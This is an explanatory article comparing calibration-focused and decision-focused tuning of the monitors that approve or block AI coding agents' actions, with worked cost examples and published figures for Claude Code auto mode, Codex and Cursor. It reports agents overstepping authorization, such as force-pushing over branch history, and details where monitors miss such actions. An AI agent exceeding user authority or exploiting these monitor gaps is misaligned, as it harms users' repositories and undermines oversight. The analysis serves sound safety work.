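# Should uncertainty estimates in AI oversight be tuned for calibration or for decisions?

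## How a monitor's score decides whether an AI agent may act

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages and call other software. It works through a task in many such steps with little human involvement. Some steps can do damage, such as when a coding agent deletes a shared branch of a repository or uploads a password to a public site. The older safeguard was to ask the user before every risky step, but users tire of the questions and approve nearly everything. The makers of several widely used coding agents have therefore moved the approval to a second model, which checks a proposed action and allows or blocks it.

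The builders of that second model can tune it in two ways. They can try to make it report accurate probabilities (this command has a 3% chance of doing harm) and then use a simple rule, based on how bad each kind of mistake would be, to turn the probability into a decision. Or they can train it directly to make decisions whose mistakes do little harm overall, whether or not any number inside it can be read as a probability. Statisticians faced this choice before AI agents existed, since forecasters, doctors and banks have all had to turn uncertain predictions into yes-or-no decisions.

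### Scores, thresholds and errors

The second model is the *monitor*. In the simplest design, it outputs a *risk score*, its estimate of how likely the action is to be harmful. A command that overwrites a repository's history might score 0.30. The *gate* is the rule that turns the score into a decision, such as "block anything above 0.05", where 0.05 is the *threshold*. A gate may also have a third option, such as handing the action to a person, but we can start with just allow and block.

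Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 proposed actions, giving 900 of them a score of 0.02 and the other 100 a score of 0.30. Eighteen of the 900 turn out to be harmful, as do 30 of the 100. With the threshold at 0.05, the gate blocks the 100 high-scoring actions, 70 of which are harmless. There are 952 harmless actions in all, so the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless actions blocked, is 70/952, or 7.4%. The *false-negative rate*, the share of harmful actions let through, is 18/48, or 37.5%. Together, these rates are the gate's *operating point*. With the same monitor and a threshold of 0.5, the gate would block nothing, so the false-positive rate would be 0% and the false-negative rate 100%.

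AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common summary of a monitor's performance that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. This monitor's AUROC is 0.78, where random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while *calibration* depends on their values. A monitor is calibrated if, among the cases it scores p, a fraction p are positive. The monitor here is exactly calibrated, since 18 of the 900 cases scored 0.02 are positive, as are 30 of the 100 scored 0.30. *Expected calibration error* measures departures from calibration. It is the average gap between the mean score and the observed frequency of positives across groups of cases with similar scores, weighted by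 group size. If the same monitor returned 0.10 and 0.90 in place of 0.02 and 0.30, the gaps would be 0.08 and 0.60, and the expected calibration error would be 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.132.

The *Brier score* combines both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the monitor's score and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. A score of 0.30 therefore adds 0.49 if the action proves harmful and 0.09 if it does not. A lower Brier score is better. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a model's expected penalty is lowest when its score equals the true probability of harm. For the 100 riskier actions, a score of 0.30 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while a score of 0.20 gives 0.22.

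### When a block costs less than a miss

Let a be the cost of blocking a harmless action and b the cost of letting a harmful one through, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the action is harmful with probability p, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)a and allowing it an expected cost of pb. Blocking is the cheaper choice when pb > (1 − p)a, which rearranges to

p > a / (a + b).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this derivation in a more general form, with a separate cost for each combination of decision and outcome. Elkan points out that the decision depends on these costs only through a single number. Multiplying every cost by ten leaves the decision unchanged, so an operator doesn't need to know the dollar cost of a deleted database, only how much worse it is than a needless interruption.

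The examples from here on use a = 1 and b = 19, so a missed harm is nineteen times as bad as a false block. The threshold is then 1/20, or 0.05, which means the gate will block some actions that are probably harmless. If it blocks 100 actions that each have a 6% risk, it will be wrong about 94 of them, for a total loss of about 94. Allowing all of them would let about six harms through, for a larger loss of about 114.

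The same rule applies to code review. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) studied language models that approve or reject software patches. Under their rule, a model rejects a patch when the probability that it is faulty exceeds a threshold, which is the harm of rejecting a good patch divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of accepting a bad one. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If accepting a bad patch is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the threshold falls to about 0.091. The estimated probability that the patch is faulty should stay the same, since the patch has not changed.

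All of this assumes that p is a probability. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, states that the formula needs calibrated probability estimates, not scores that only rank cases. The table shows how much this matters by comparing the two-score monitor with two others on the same 1,000 actions, at costs of 1 and 19 and a threshold of 0.05.

| Monitor | Scores | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Total cost |
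|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.02 and 0.30 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.039 | 412 |
| Same ranking, inflated scores | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 952 |
| Same score for every action | 0.048 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.046 | 912 |

The inflated monitor ranks actions exactly as well as the calibrated one, but both of its scores are above 0.05, so the gate blocks every action. This costs more than the 912 of having no monitor. The third monitor reports the overall frequency of harm, 4.8%, for every action. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score is always below 0.05, so the gate never blocks anything. The Brier score doesn't track cost very closely either. The first and third monitors differ by 0.007 on it, while one costs less than half as much as the other.

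### Claude Code auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a gate of this general kind, and Anthropic has published enough about it to put numbers into the formula. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) starts with the problem of approval fatigue, reporting that users accept 93% of the permission requests they get. Auto mode replaces most of those requests with a monitor.

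Many actions never reach the monitor. Claude Code allows file reads, searches and whatever the user's own narrow rules permit, as well as edits inside the project directory, because the user can review those edits through version control. The monitor checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and file operations outside the project. At launch, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two stages. Stage 1 produces a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. Otherwise, stage 2 takes the same input, reasons step by step in writing, and gives the final verdict.

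Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision, and it strips out the results of tool calls because they could contain hostile instructions planted in a file or web page. When Anthropic included both, results worsened on its test set of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. But if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the monitor's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the identifier or invented it.

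The session continues after a block. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer route. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

Anthropic measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured the false-negative rate separately on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. The overeager actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

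| | False positives, real traffic | False negatives, 52 real cases | False negatives, synthetic data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The gate blocks an action only if it fails both stages, so stage 2 can release actions but cannot add new blocks. It releases about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the real overeager actions that stage 1 caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorized by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission to force-push over the branch's history.

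Whether stage 2 is worth having depends on the costs and on how common harmful actions are. Let h be the share of actions reaching the monitor that are harmful. The expected cost per action is 0.085(1 − h)a + 0.066hb with stage 1 alone and 0.004(1 − h)a + 0.17hb with the full pipeline. The full pipeline is cheaper when 0.104hb < 0.081(1 − h)a, or

h / (1 − h) < 0.78 × a / b.

At b/a = 19, this means the full pipeline does better than stage 1 alone when fewer than about 3.9% of actions are harmful. If 1% of 10,000 actions are harmful, the total loss is about 967 for stage 1 alone and about 363 for the full pipeline, counting a false block as 1 and a missed harm as 19. The full pipeline's loss is lower almost entirely because it makes about 800 fewer needless blocks. If 10% are harmful, stage 1 alone does better, with a loss of about 2,019 against 3,266. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad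 as a false block, which is plausible for a wiped production database, the full pipeline does better only when fewer than about 0.08% of actions, or one in 1,300, are harmful.

These break-even points are less certain than they appear. The gap between 6.6% and 17% is only about five actions out of 52. At a ratio of 19, the break-even point would be 6.9% if the gap were three actions and 2.7% if it were eight. A 95% interval around the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. The calculation also treats all false blocks as equally harmful, which is inconsistent with the twenty-refusal limit. A harmless session hits that limit after about 235 monitored actions on average at a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%. A needless block does little harm if the agent simply tries again, but more if a person has to step in, which auto mode is meant to avoid.

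The rates also depend as much on the test cases as on the gate. In August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans, it published a trial in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers stopped 13.6% of those commands and auto mode stopped 89%, a false-negative rate of 11%. The rate was 12% on synthetic attacks built by the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic gave the monitor more context about the repository.

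Outside tests have found worse results. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites one with a false-negative rate as high as 81%, in which more than a third of the actions were outside what the monitor is meant to check. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the monitor, on operations tasks with deliberately vague requests. The monitor let through 13 of 24 actions outside the user's authorization and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

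Yang and colleagues attribute the monitor's errors to its not having the relevant rule. Across the three products they tested, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke restrictions that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output. When they added a statement of the permitted scope and resubmitted the same Claude Code actions, misses fell from 67% to 8% and false blocks from 42% to 2%. (The 67% comes from a repeat run on the original requests; the monitor's verdicts vary from run to run.) Neither a different threshold nor better calibration could have achieved this, because a calibrated probability computed without the rule would have been close to the base rate for authorized and unauthorized actions alike.

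Both stages of the March design output yes or no, not a probability. An operator who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block can't lower the threshold, because the design doesn't provide one to adjust. The published design has two operating points, and anything in between would require new instructions or a new model. An engineer could use the probability the language model assigns to the token "yes" as a risk score, but someone would still have to check it against outcomes. Newer versions may do something like this. Yang and colleagues mention "approval thresholds" that Claude Code sets for its monitor, but they don't describe them.

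OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, at first used a numerical threshold. *Add guardian approval MVP*, a change to its source code, introduced a reviewer that automatically approved an action only if its risk score was below 80. If the score were a percentage chance of harm, 80 would be a strange threshold. In a worked example in the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a threshold of 0.8 follows from treating a false positive as four times as bad as a false negative, whereas a safety gate should treat false negatives as worse. Presumably 80 was a grade on some scale of severity. The formula behind the survey's threshold can't be applied to such a grade until someone counts how often actions graded 80 do harm.

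Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the released version, called Auto-review, approved 99.1% of the actions it reviewed in OpenAI's internal traffic and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The code editor Cursor has a feature of the same name. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's monitor blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. The 4% includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is not an error rate. Cursor's monitor also returns only allow or block. When it allowed the same case six times and blocked it four times, the developers took the split as a sign of an unclear policy and tightened the instructions, though they could also have read it as a risk score of 0.4.

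### Where the costs can enter

Three separate things are open to tuning in a monitor and its gate, and arguments about calibration often run them together.

The *training loss* is the quantity that training minimizes. It affects everything that follows, including how the monitor ranks actions. *Recalibration* happens after training and uses labelled cases to fit a map from the monitor's raw scores to observed frequencies. For the inflated monitor above, the map would send 0.10 to 0.02 and 0.90 to 0.30. The usual maps don't change the ranking. The threshold sets the score at which the gate's decision changes, without altering the scores or their ranking.

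Recalibrating the inflated monitor and keeping the threshold at 0.05 would reduce the total cost from 952 to 412. Leaving its scores alone and raising the threshold to 0.5 would have the same effect. Neither change can reduce the total below 412, because 342 of it comes from 18 harmful actions that have the same low score as 882 harmless ones. Only a monitor that can tell them apart, through different training or better information, can reduce that part.

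A designer can account for how bad each kind of error is by setting the threshold at a/(a + b) or by changing the training. The simplest change to training is to weight the examples, and Elkan proved how large the weights must be. A standard classifier, which cuts at 0.5, will behave as if it cut at 0.05 if each harmless example gets 1/19 of its normal weight. With ideal learning, the two-score monitor would then return about 0.28 and 0.89, and a gate that cut at 0.5 would block the same 100 actions. But the scores would no longer match the true risk, since an action with a 5% risk would score 0.5.

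With a perfect learner and fixed costs, it makes no difference whether the costs are applied during training or afterwards. Elkan nevertheless recommended training on the data as given and applying the costs afterwards, because he found that reweighting had little effect on the methods he examined, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. He also noticed that naive Bayes classifiers tend to rank cases correctly but get the probabilities wrong, so he suggested choosing their threshold by experiment. He did not analyze neural networks. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) still lists reweighting the loss, resampling the data and recalibrating the probabilities as the traditional options, and warns that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when the underlying probabilities are poor.

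In monitors built on language models, costs can also affect the score through the prompt. An instruction such as "Err on the side of blocking" expresses a judgement about costs. Kudum and colleagues showed four reviewing systems the same patches and evidence twice, once with a prompt that stated equal costs and once with a prompt that stated costs of ten to one and the matching threshold. The reported probability of failure changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the system. For three of the four, the change was clearly larger than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. An operator who wants to keep costs out of the score may therefore be letting them in without noticing.

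The dispute is whether costs should be used only to set the threshold or also in training. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction, between adding the cost structure after training, which calibration makes possible, and building it in during learning. Those who would build it in point out that real monitors have limited data and capacity and will get some probabilities wrong. At a threshold of 0.05, mistaking a 3% risk for an 8% risk changes the decision, while mistaking a 60% risk for a 90% risk does not, yet the Brier score penalizes the second mistake 36 times as heavily. They therefore prefer to train on the costs of the decisions. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) is mostly about the uses of calibration, but it supports part of this argument by noting that, for one fixed threshold, a score need only be calibrated at that threshold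 and fall on the correct side of it everywhere else.

People who oppose building the relative harm of errors into training reply that thresholds rarely stay fixed. If an operator with a calibrated monitor decides that a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, rather than 19 times, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.001 and the monitor doesn't need retraining. But a monitor trained around the ratio of 19 may have learned very little about how to distinguish a risk of one in 500 from one in 5,000.

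## The case for calibrated probabilities

People who want monitors to report accurate probabilities argue that a gate does two separate jobs. It estimates how likely an action is to do harm, which is a question of fact, and it decides how much risk to accept, which depends on whose database is at stake and how much its owners mind interruptions. If the monitor's score is a calibrated probability, each operator can set their own risk threshold by putting their own losses into a/(a + b). Weather services already work like this, since the same forecast serves people deciding about umbrellas, garden parties and sprinklers. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) describes the appeal as a single service whose predictions are useful to everyone, whatever each user stands to lose.

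### Acting on the score as if it were true

The central argument for calibration is that treating a calibrated score as the true risk gives the best rule that uses only the score. Such a rule must treat all actions with the same score alike. If the monitor is calibrated, a fraction v of the actions with score v are harmful. Let a be the loss from blocking a harmless action and b the loss from allowing a harmful one. The average loss per action in this group is then (1 − v)a if the operator blocks them and vb if the operator allows them. An operator who believed that every action in the group had a risk of exactly v would compare the same two numbers and pick the smaller, which is the best choice for the group. The total loss is the sum over all groups, so choosing this way at every score minimizes it.

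The argument doesn't depend on a and b. It also covers gates with more options, such as handing an action to a person, because the average loss from each option within a group depends only on v. Gopalan and Hu (2025) prove the general version in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*. They also prove the converse, that a monitor must be calibrated if acting on its score as if it were true is the best policy for every possible decision.

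In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call this guarantee "no regrets" and pair it with "no surprises", which means that the loss an operator would forecast from the scores alone equals, on average, the actual loss. With the calibrated two-score monitor from the earlier example and a threshold of 0.05, the operator would correctly forecast 70 false blocks and 18 missed harms. With the inflated monitor, the operator would expect to block 820 harmless actions but would actually block 952.

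The guarantee compares the operator only with people who see the same score and nothing else. Someone who also reads the command may do much better, and a better monitor certainly could.

### The price of trusting a miscalibrated score

Real monitors are never exactly calibrated, so it matters how much an operator loses by trusting their scores. For a single decision problem, this loss is the difference in average payoff between an operator who takes the scores at face value and one who first remaps them in the way that gives the best results. The best remapping is recalibration to the observed frequencies of harm. *Calibration decision loss*, introduced by Hu and Wu in 2024, is the largest such loss over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1.

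If a false block counts as 1 and a missed harm as 19, trusting the inflated monitor instead of recalibrating it adds 540 to the total loss over 1,000 actions. Rescaling so that a missed harm counts as 1 makes the added loss about 0.028 per action. Other operators would lose more. For a gate that can only allow or block, the added loss is largest when a missed harm is just over nine times as bad as a false block, which puts the threshold just below the monitor's lower score of 0.10. On the same scale, that loss is 0.08 per action.

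Gopalan and Hu give bounds that connect this measure to expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE.

The inflated monitor's ECE is 0.132, so its calibration decision loss must be between 0.017 and 0.264. The range is wide because the loss depends on where the errors fall, and Gopalan and Hu show with two examples that neither bound can be tightened much. In the first, every case has a 55% chance of being positive and the predictor always reports 50%. Someone who guesses "negative" because of that report is right 45% of the time, when the opposite guess would be right 55% of the time, so an ECE of 0.05 leads to a calibration decision loss of 0.10. In the second, the scores are spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, and each is 0.05 too high. The ECE is again 0.05, but the calibration decision loss is below 0.003, because at any threshold only about one case in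 twenty is on the wrong side, and those cases are all close calls.

Gopalan and colleagues show that, in general, no finite number of labelled cases is enough to estimate calibration decision loss. If the remapping can be any function, it can treat every distinct score separately, and most scores may appear only once in the data. Estimation becomes possible if the remapping must preserve the order of the scores, and the number of labelled cases needed then grows roughly as one over the square of the allowed error. Requiring only that the remapping be smooth is not enough.

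*Isotonic regression*, a standard recalibration method, sorts cases by score and then, starting from the raw outcomes, merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scored group has the higher frequency of harm. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the resulting remapping does about as well on every proper loss as any other remapping that preserves the order of the scores. An engineer can therefore recalibrate a monitor without knowing who will use it or how they weigh missed harms against false alarms.

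### One model for many costs

So far the comparison has been between different uses of the same score. Someone who would rather train a monitor directly on losses of 1 and 19 will want a stronger guarantee, that the general-purpose monitor's decisions lead to losses as low as the specialized one's. This guarantee is called *omniprediction*. A predictor is an omnipredictor for a class of decision rules, such as all networks of a given size, if, for every loss function in some large family, acting on its predictions gives a loss at most a small amount ε above that of the best rule in the class for that loss function. The operator can choose the loss function after training without changing the predictor.

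Calibration needs only a modest addition to be enough for this. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) uses two conditions. *Multiaccuracy* requires that the predictor's errors have almost no correlation with a set of tests built from the candidate rules and losses. *Proper calibration* requires the errors to cancel out above and below every possible threshold, which is weaker than full calibration, where they must cancel out at every individual score.

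The weaker condition makes it possible to learn omnipredictors from far fewer examples. An earlier algorithm needed a sample that grew as 1/ε¹⁰, while minimizing a single loss needs about 1/ε² examples. Halving ε would multiply the first number by 1,024 and the second by four. Okoroafor and colleagues nearly close the gap. When predictions come one after another, their method's accumulated excess loss matches the best possible for a single known loss, up to a logarithmic factor. They obtain a similar result for learning from a fixed dataset.

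On this evidence, leaving open how bad each kind of error is need not require much more data than fixing it in advance. But the guarantee applies to algorithms designed to provide it, and a monitor trained in the ordinary way on log loss may not have it. The guarantee also compares the predictor only with rules from the chosen class. The efficient version for fixed datasets returns a randomized predictor, which uses one of many candidate rules each time, so the same command could pass the monitor on one attempt and fail on the next.

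Lu and colleagues extend omniprediction to outcomes that are quantities, such as the amount of damage, for losses that change smoothly with the outcome. Their method is the first for such losses that needs only polynomially more data as the allowed error ε shrinks; earlier bounds grew exponentially. When there are several quantities to predict at once, their general bound still grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

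*Decision calibration*, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a weaker requirement than full calibration. It requires predictions to be right on average among the cases that lead to the same decision. A gate with a threshold of 0.05 meets it if the average score of the blocked actions equals the share of them that are harmful, and the same holds for the allowed actions. The operator then could not have reduced losses by allowing everything the gate blocked, or by blocking everything it allowed.

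Suppose the 900 low-risk actions in the earlier example were split evenly between scores of 0.01 and 0.03, while the true frequency of harm was 2% in each group. The monitor would be slightly miscalibrated but decision calibrated for this gate, since the average score among allowed actions would still be 0.02. A different operator, for whom a miss is 39 times as bad as a false block, would have a threshold of 0.025 and would block the 450 actions scored 0.03. Counting each false block as a loss of 1, blocking them would give a total loss of 441, while allowing them would give 351. Decision calibration therefore holds only for the loss functions that someone checked, unless the designer requires it for a whole family of them.

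Decision calibration helps most when the outcome has many parts, because full calibration then takes an impractical amount of data. But even decision calibration can be hard to verify. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes each loss as a weighted sum of m features of the outcome. It shows that when users always take the action that looks best, the number of samples needed to check decision calibration grows at least as fast as the square root of m. If users instead choose at random, strongly favouring the actions that look better, the number no longer depends on m, and an algorithm can correct an existing predictor without increasing its squared error. A gate that only needs to know whether an action is harmful avoids this problem because it predicts a single yes-or-no outcome.

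### How scoring rules weight the thresholds

Omniprediction algorithms are recent, and most builders who want good probabilities simply train on log loss or the Brier score. This also has a justification in terms of decisions. Rescale the costs so that a + b = 1. A gate with threshold c then pays c for a false block and 1 − c for a miss. A harmless action with score s gets blocked at every threshold below s, so its total cost over all thresholds is

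∫₀ˢ c dc = s²/2.

A harmful action with score s gets through at every threshold above s, for a total of

∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − s)²/2.

Doubling these gives s² and (1 − s)², the two possible Brier penalties. The Brier score is therefore twice the average cost of the gate's decisions, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the same integral. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the idea to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and credit Schervish with interpreting it, in 1989, as an average over decision problems. (They state the Brier result without the factor of 2, which makes no difference when comparing monitors.)

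*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out Schervish's general theorem that every sufficiently regular proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted sum of threshold costs, and that every such sum with nonnegative weights is a proper scoring rule. For log loss, the weight at threshold c is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 21 at 0.05 and about 1,000 at 0.001. Log loss gives the same total weight to cost ratios b/a from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000.

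A builder who doesn't know how bad each kind of error will be can therefore use a proper scoring rule, which averages performance over many possible operators with different thresholds. If the gate is fixed at 0.05, most of that average is irrelevant. The Brier score gives 2% of its weight to thresholds between 0.04 and 0.06, and half to thresholds above 0.5, which are right only for an operator who thinks a needless block is worse than a missed harm.

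This explains why the Brier score barely separated the calibrated two-score monitor from the one that always reported 0.048. Both gates would block everything at thresholds below 0.02 and allow everything at thresholds above 0.30, so the two monitors lead to different decisions only in between. The gap in expected loss is near its largest at a threshold of 0.05, but the Brier score averages the gap over all thresholds, including those where it is zero.

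Assel and colleagues made the same complaint in medical statistics in 2017, arguing that the Brier score includes trade-offs no clinician would accept. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over the plausible range of thresholds. For the Brier score, this amounts to moving any predicted probability outside the range to the nearest end before computing the penalty, then subtracting a constant. An operator who knows only that a miss is between 10 and 1,000 times as bad as a false block would use thresholds from about 0.001 to 0.091. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) keeps the full range but gives more weight to the thresholds that matter most to the user.

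If a builder narrows the range to the single threshold of 0.05, the penalty measures only the losses from the gate's own decisions. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that such a rule is still proper but gives the same penalty to any two scores on the same side of the threshold. Training a monitor on it would therefore not favor a score of 0.06 over 0.95 for a case whose true risk is 6%. Supporters of calibrated probabilities argue that this loses information another operator might need.

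### Costs that change with the action

Even if an operator never changes how it weighs errors, a single agent needs several thresholds for blocking its actions. Deleting a temporary file might be only four times as bad as a needless block, which gives a threshold of 0.2, while wiping a production database calls for one near 0.001. The same calibrated score works with both thresholds, whereas a monitor trained on the error weights would need them as an extra input.

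One score can also trigger several responses, such as logging at one level of risk and blocking at a higher one. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for agents that use tools, has two thresholds on one risk score. A small statistical model computes the score from nine features of the agent's plan, including its length and whether any step is irreversible. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, reduced the score's ECE by a factor of about 6.5. The developers want the thresholds to match actual rates of unsafe plans. Their results also show that calibration doesn't always affect decisions. On roughly 64 synthetic test plans, thresholds of 0.30 and 0.10 gave the same F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) as thresholds of 0.75 and 0.70.

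Another argument for using a separate rule to weigh the consequences of errors is that language models do this poorly themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models answered exam questions under increasing penalties for wrong answers and could decline to answer. Their stated confidence stayed about as well calibrated, but they didn't decline more often when the penalties made that the better choice. Kudum and colleagues, by contrast, found that stating the consequences of errors in the prompt changed the reported probabilities. Asking the model for a probability without mentioning those consequences, then using ordinary code to compare it with the threshold, addresses both problems.

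An auditor can also test whether a monitor's probabilities are calibrated. The auditor can collect actions that the monitor scored near 0.05, have people label them, and check whether about 5% are harmful. With 1,000 such actions, the observed rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. Smaller risks require more labels. If 10,000 actions score 0.001 and 10 prove harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from half the observed rate to nearly double it.

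The auditor should not rely on ECE alone, since it can jump after a trivial change. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two kinds of case, one always positive and the other never. A predictor that reports 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero. Changing the reports to 0.501 for the first and 0.499 for the second raises the ECE to 0.499, although the predictions have hardly changed and are, if anything, more informative. The usual practice of sorting scores into bins may or may not hide the jump, depending on where the bin edges fall.

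### The monitor that always reports 1%

A perfectly calibrated monitor can still be useless, like the one that gave every action the same score. If 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and the monitor always reports 0.01, the gate lets through all 100 harmful actions in 10,000. With the usual penalties for errors, that is a loss of 1,900, compared with about 363 for Claude Code's full pipeline at the error rates Anthropic reported. The proof above doesn't rule out this monitor, because allowing everything is the best rule for someone who knows only the number 0.01.

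Advocates of calibration accept the point. Gopalan and Hu list it among the limitations of calibration, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that DeGroot and Fienberg had already separated calibration from "refinement", the ability to tell cases apart, in 1983. A calibrated monitor must also discriminate between cases, and the Brier score measures how well it does both. It splits into three parts, which *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) writes out for models that judge whether text is safe:

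Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

The *calibration* term is the average squared gap between each score and the observed frequency of harm at that score, so zero is best. *Resolution* is the variance of those observed frequencies across cases. It is high when the monitor separates dangerous actions from safe ones, and zero when every action gets the same score. *Uncertainty* is the overall rate of harm times one minus that rate, and no monitor can change it. For the three monitors in the earlier example, the parts are:

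| Monitor | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 | 0.0071 | 0.0457 | 0.0386 |
| Same ranking, inflated scores | 0.0418 | 0.0071 | 0.0457 | 0.0804 |
| Same score for every action | 0 | 0 | 0.0457 | 0.0457 |

Recalibrating the inflated monitor removes its calibration term without changing its resolution, since the usual recalibration maps cannot reorder cases. Recalibration cannot fix the constant monitor's lack of resolution, because that monitor gives every case the same probability.

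When harm is rare, the total Brier score can be misleading. The monitor that always reports 1% scores 0.0099, which looks excellent, but that score comes entirely from the uncertainty term. For rare harms, the resolution term or the losses from the resulting decisions give a better comparison of monitors.

Training on the Brier score doesn't guarantee improvement in both calibration and discrimination. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports on an agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that learned to state its chance of success with the Brier score as part of its training signal. Its ECE fell by about 0.30. Its AUROC, which measured how well its early confidence predicted whether it ever solved the task, changed by −0.008, with an interval from −0.127 to 0.111. The agent stopped overestimating itself, but there is no sign that it got better at telling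 which tasks it would fail. The interval is too wide to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

### How well calibrated guard models are

The best evidence on safety monitors comes from guard models, which classify prompts and chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Most of them give their verdict as a word, and researchers take the probability the model assigns to that word as its confidence. In these studies, expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between that confidence and how often the verdict is right.

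*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. Several of the models made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%. On prompts designed to get around safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy even though its verdicts were mostly right.

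Two studies from September 2026 show improvement since then, though on different sets of benchmarks. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that hides parts of the text, tries to reconstruct them under the label "safe" and again under "unsafe", and bases its score on which label works better, rather than predicting a verdict word. Its average ECE was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking cases across all thresholds, with an average precision-recall area of 94.1 against 92.7. But at the standard threshold of 0.5, the new guard had the higher F1 score, 84.9 against 82.8. This is some support for the calibration view, since the better-calibrated guard did better at a threshold nobody had tuned for it.

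*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The guards had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models, all of which were overconfident. *Temperature scaling* reduced ECE by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0 without changing any verdict. It divides a model's log-odds by a single number, fitted on labelled data, before converting them to a probability. The fitted numbers ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and at 9.0 a stated 99% becomes about 62%.

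Hu's results also include a real counterpart of the useless calibrated monitor. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest, 0.368, but missed only 8%, though it also flagged 85% of the harmless items. Suppose 1% of items are harmful, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, and a miss counts as 19. If the five models kept their default verdicts, their error rates imply losses of about 199 to 854 per 1,000 items, while flagging nothing would lose 190. The default cut-off of 0.5 treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. Calibrated scores would let an operator adjust the cut-off to reflect the difference, after correcting for harm being much rarer than in the benchmark.

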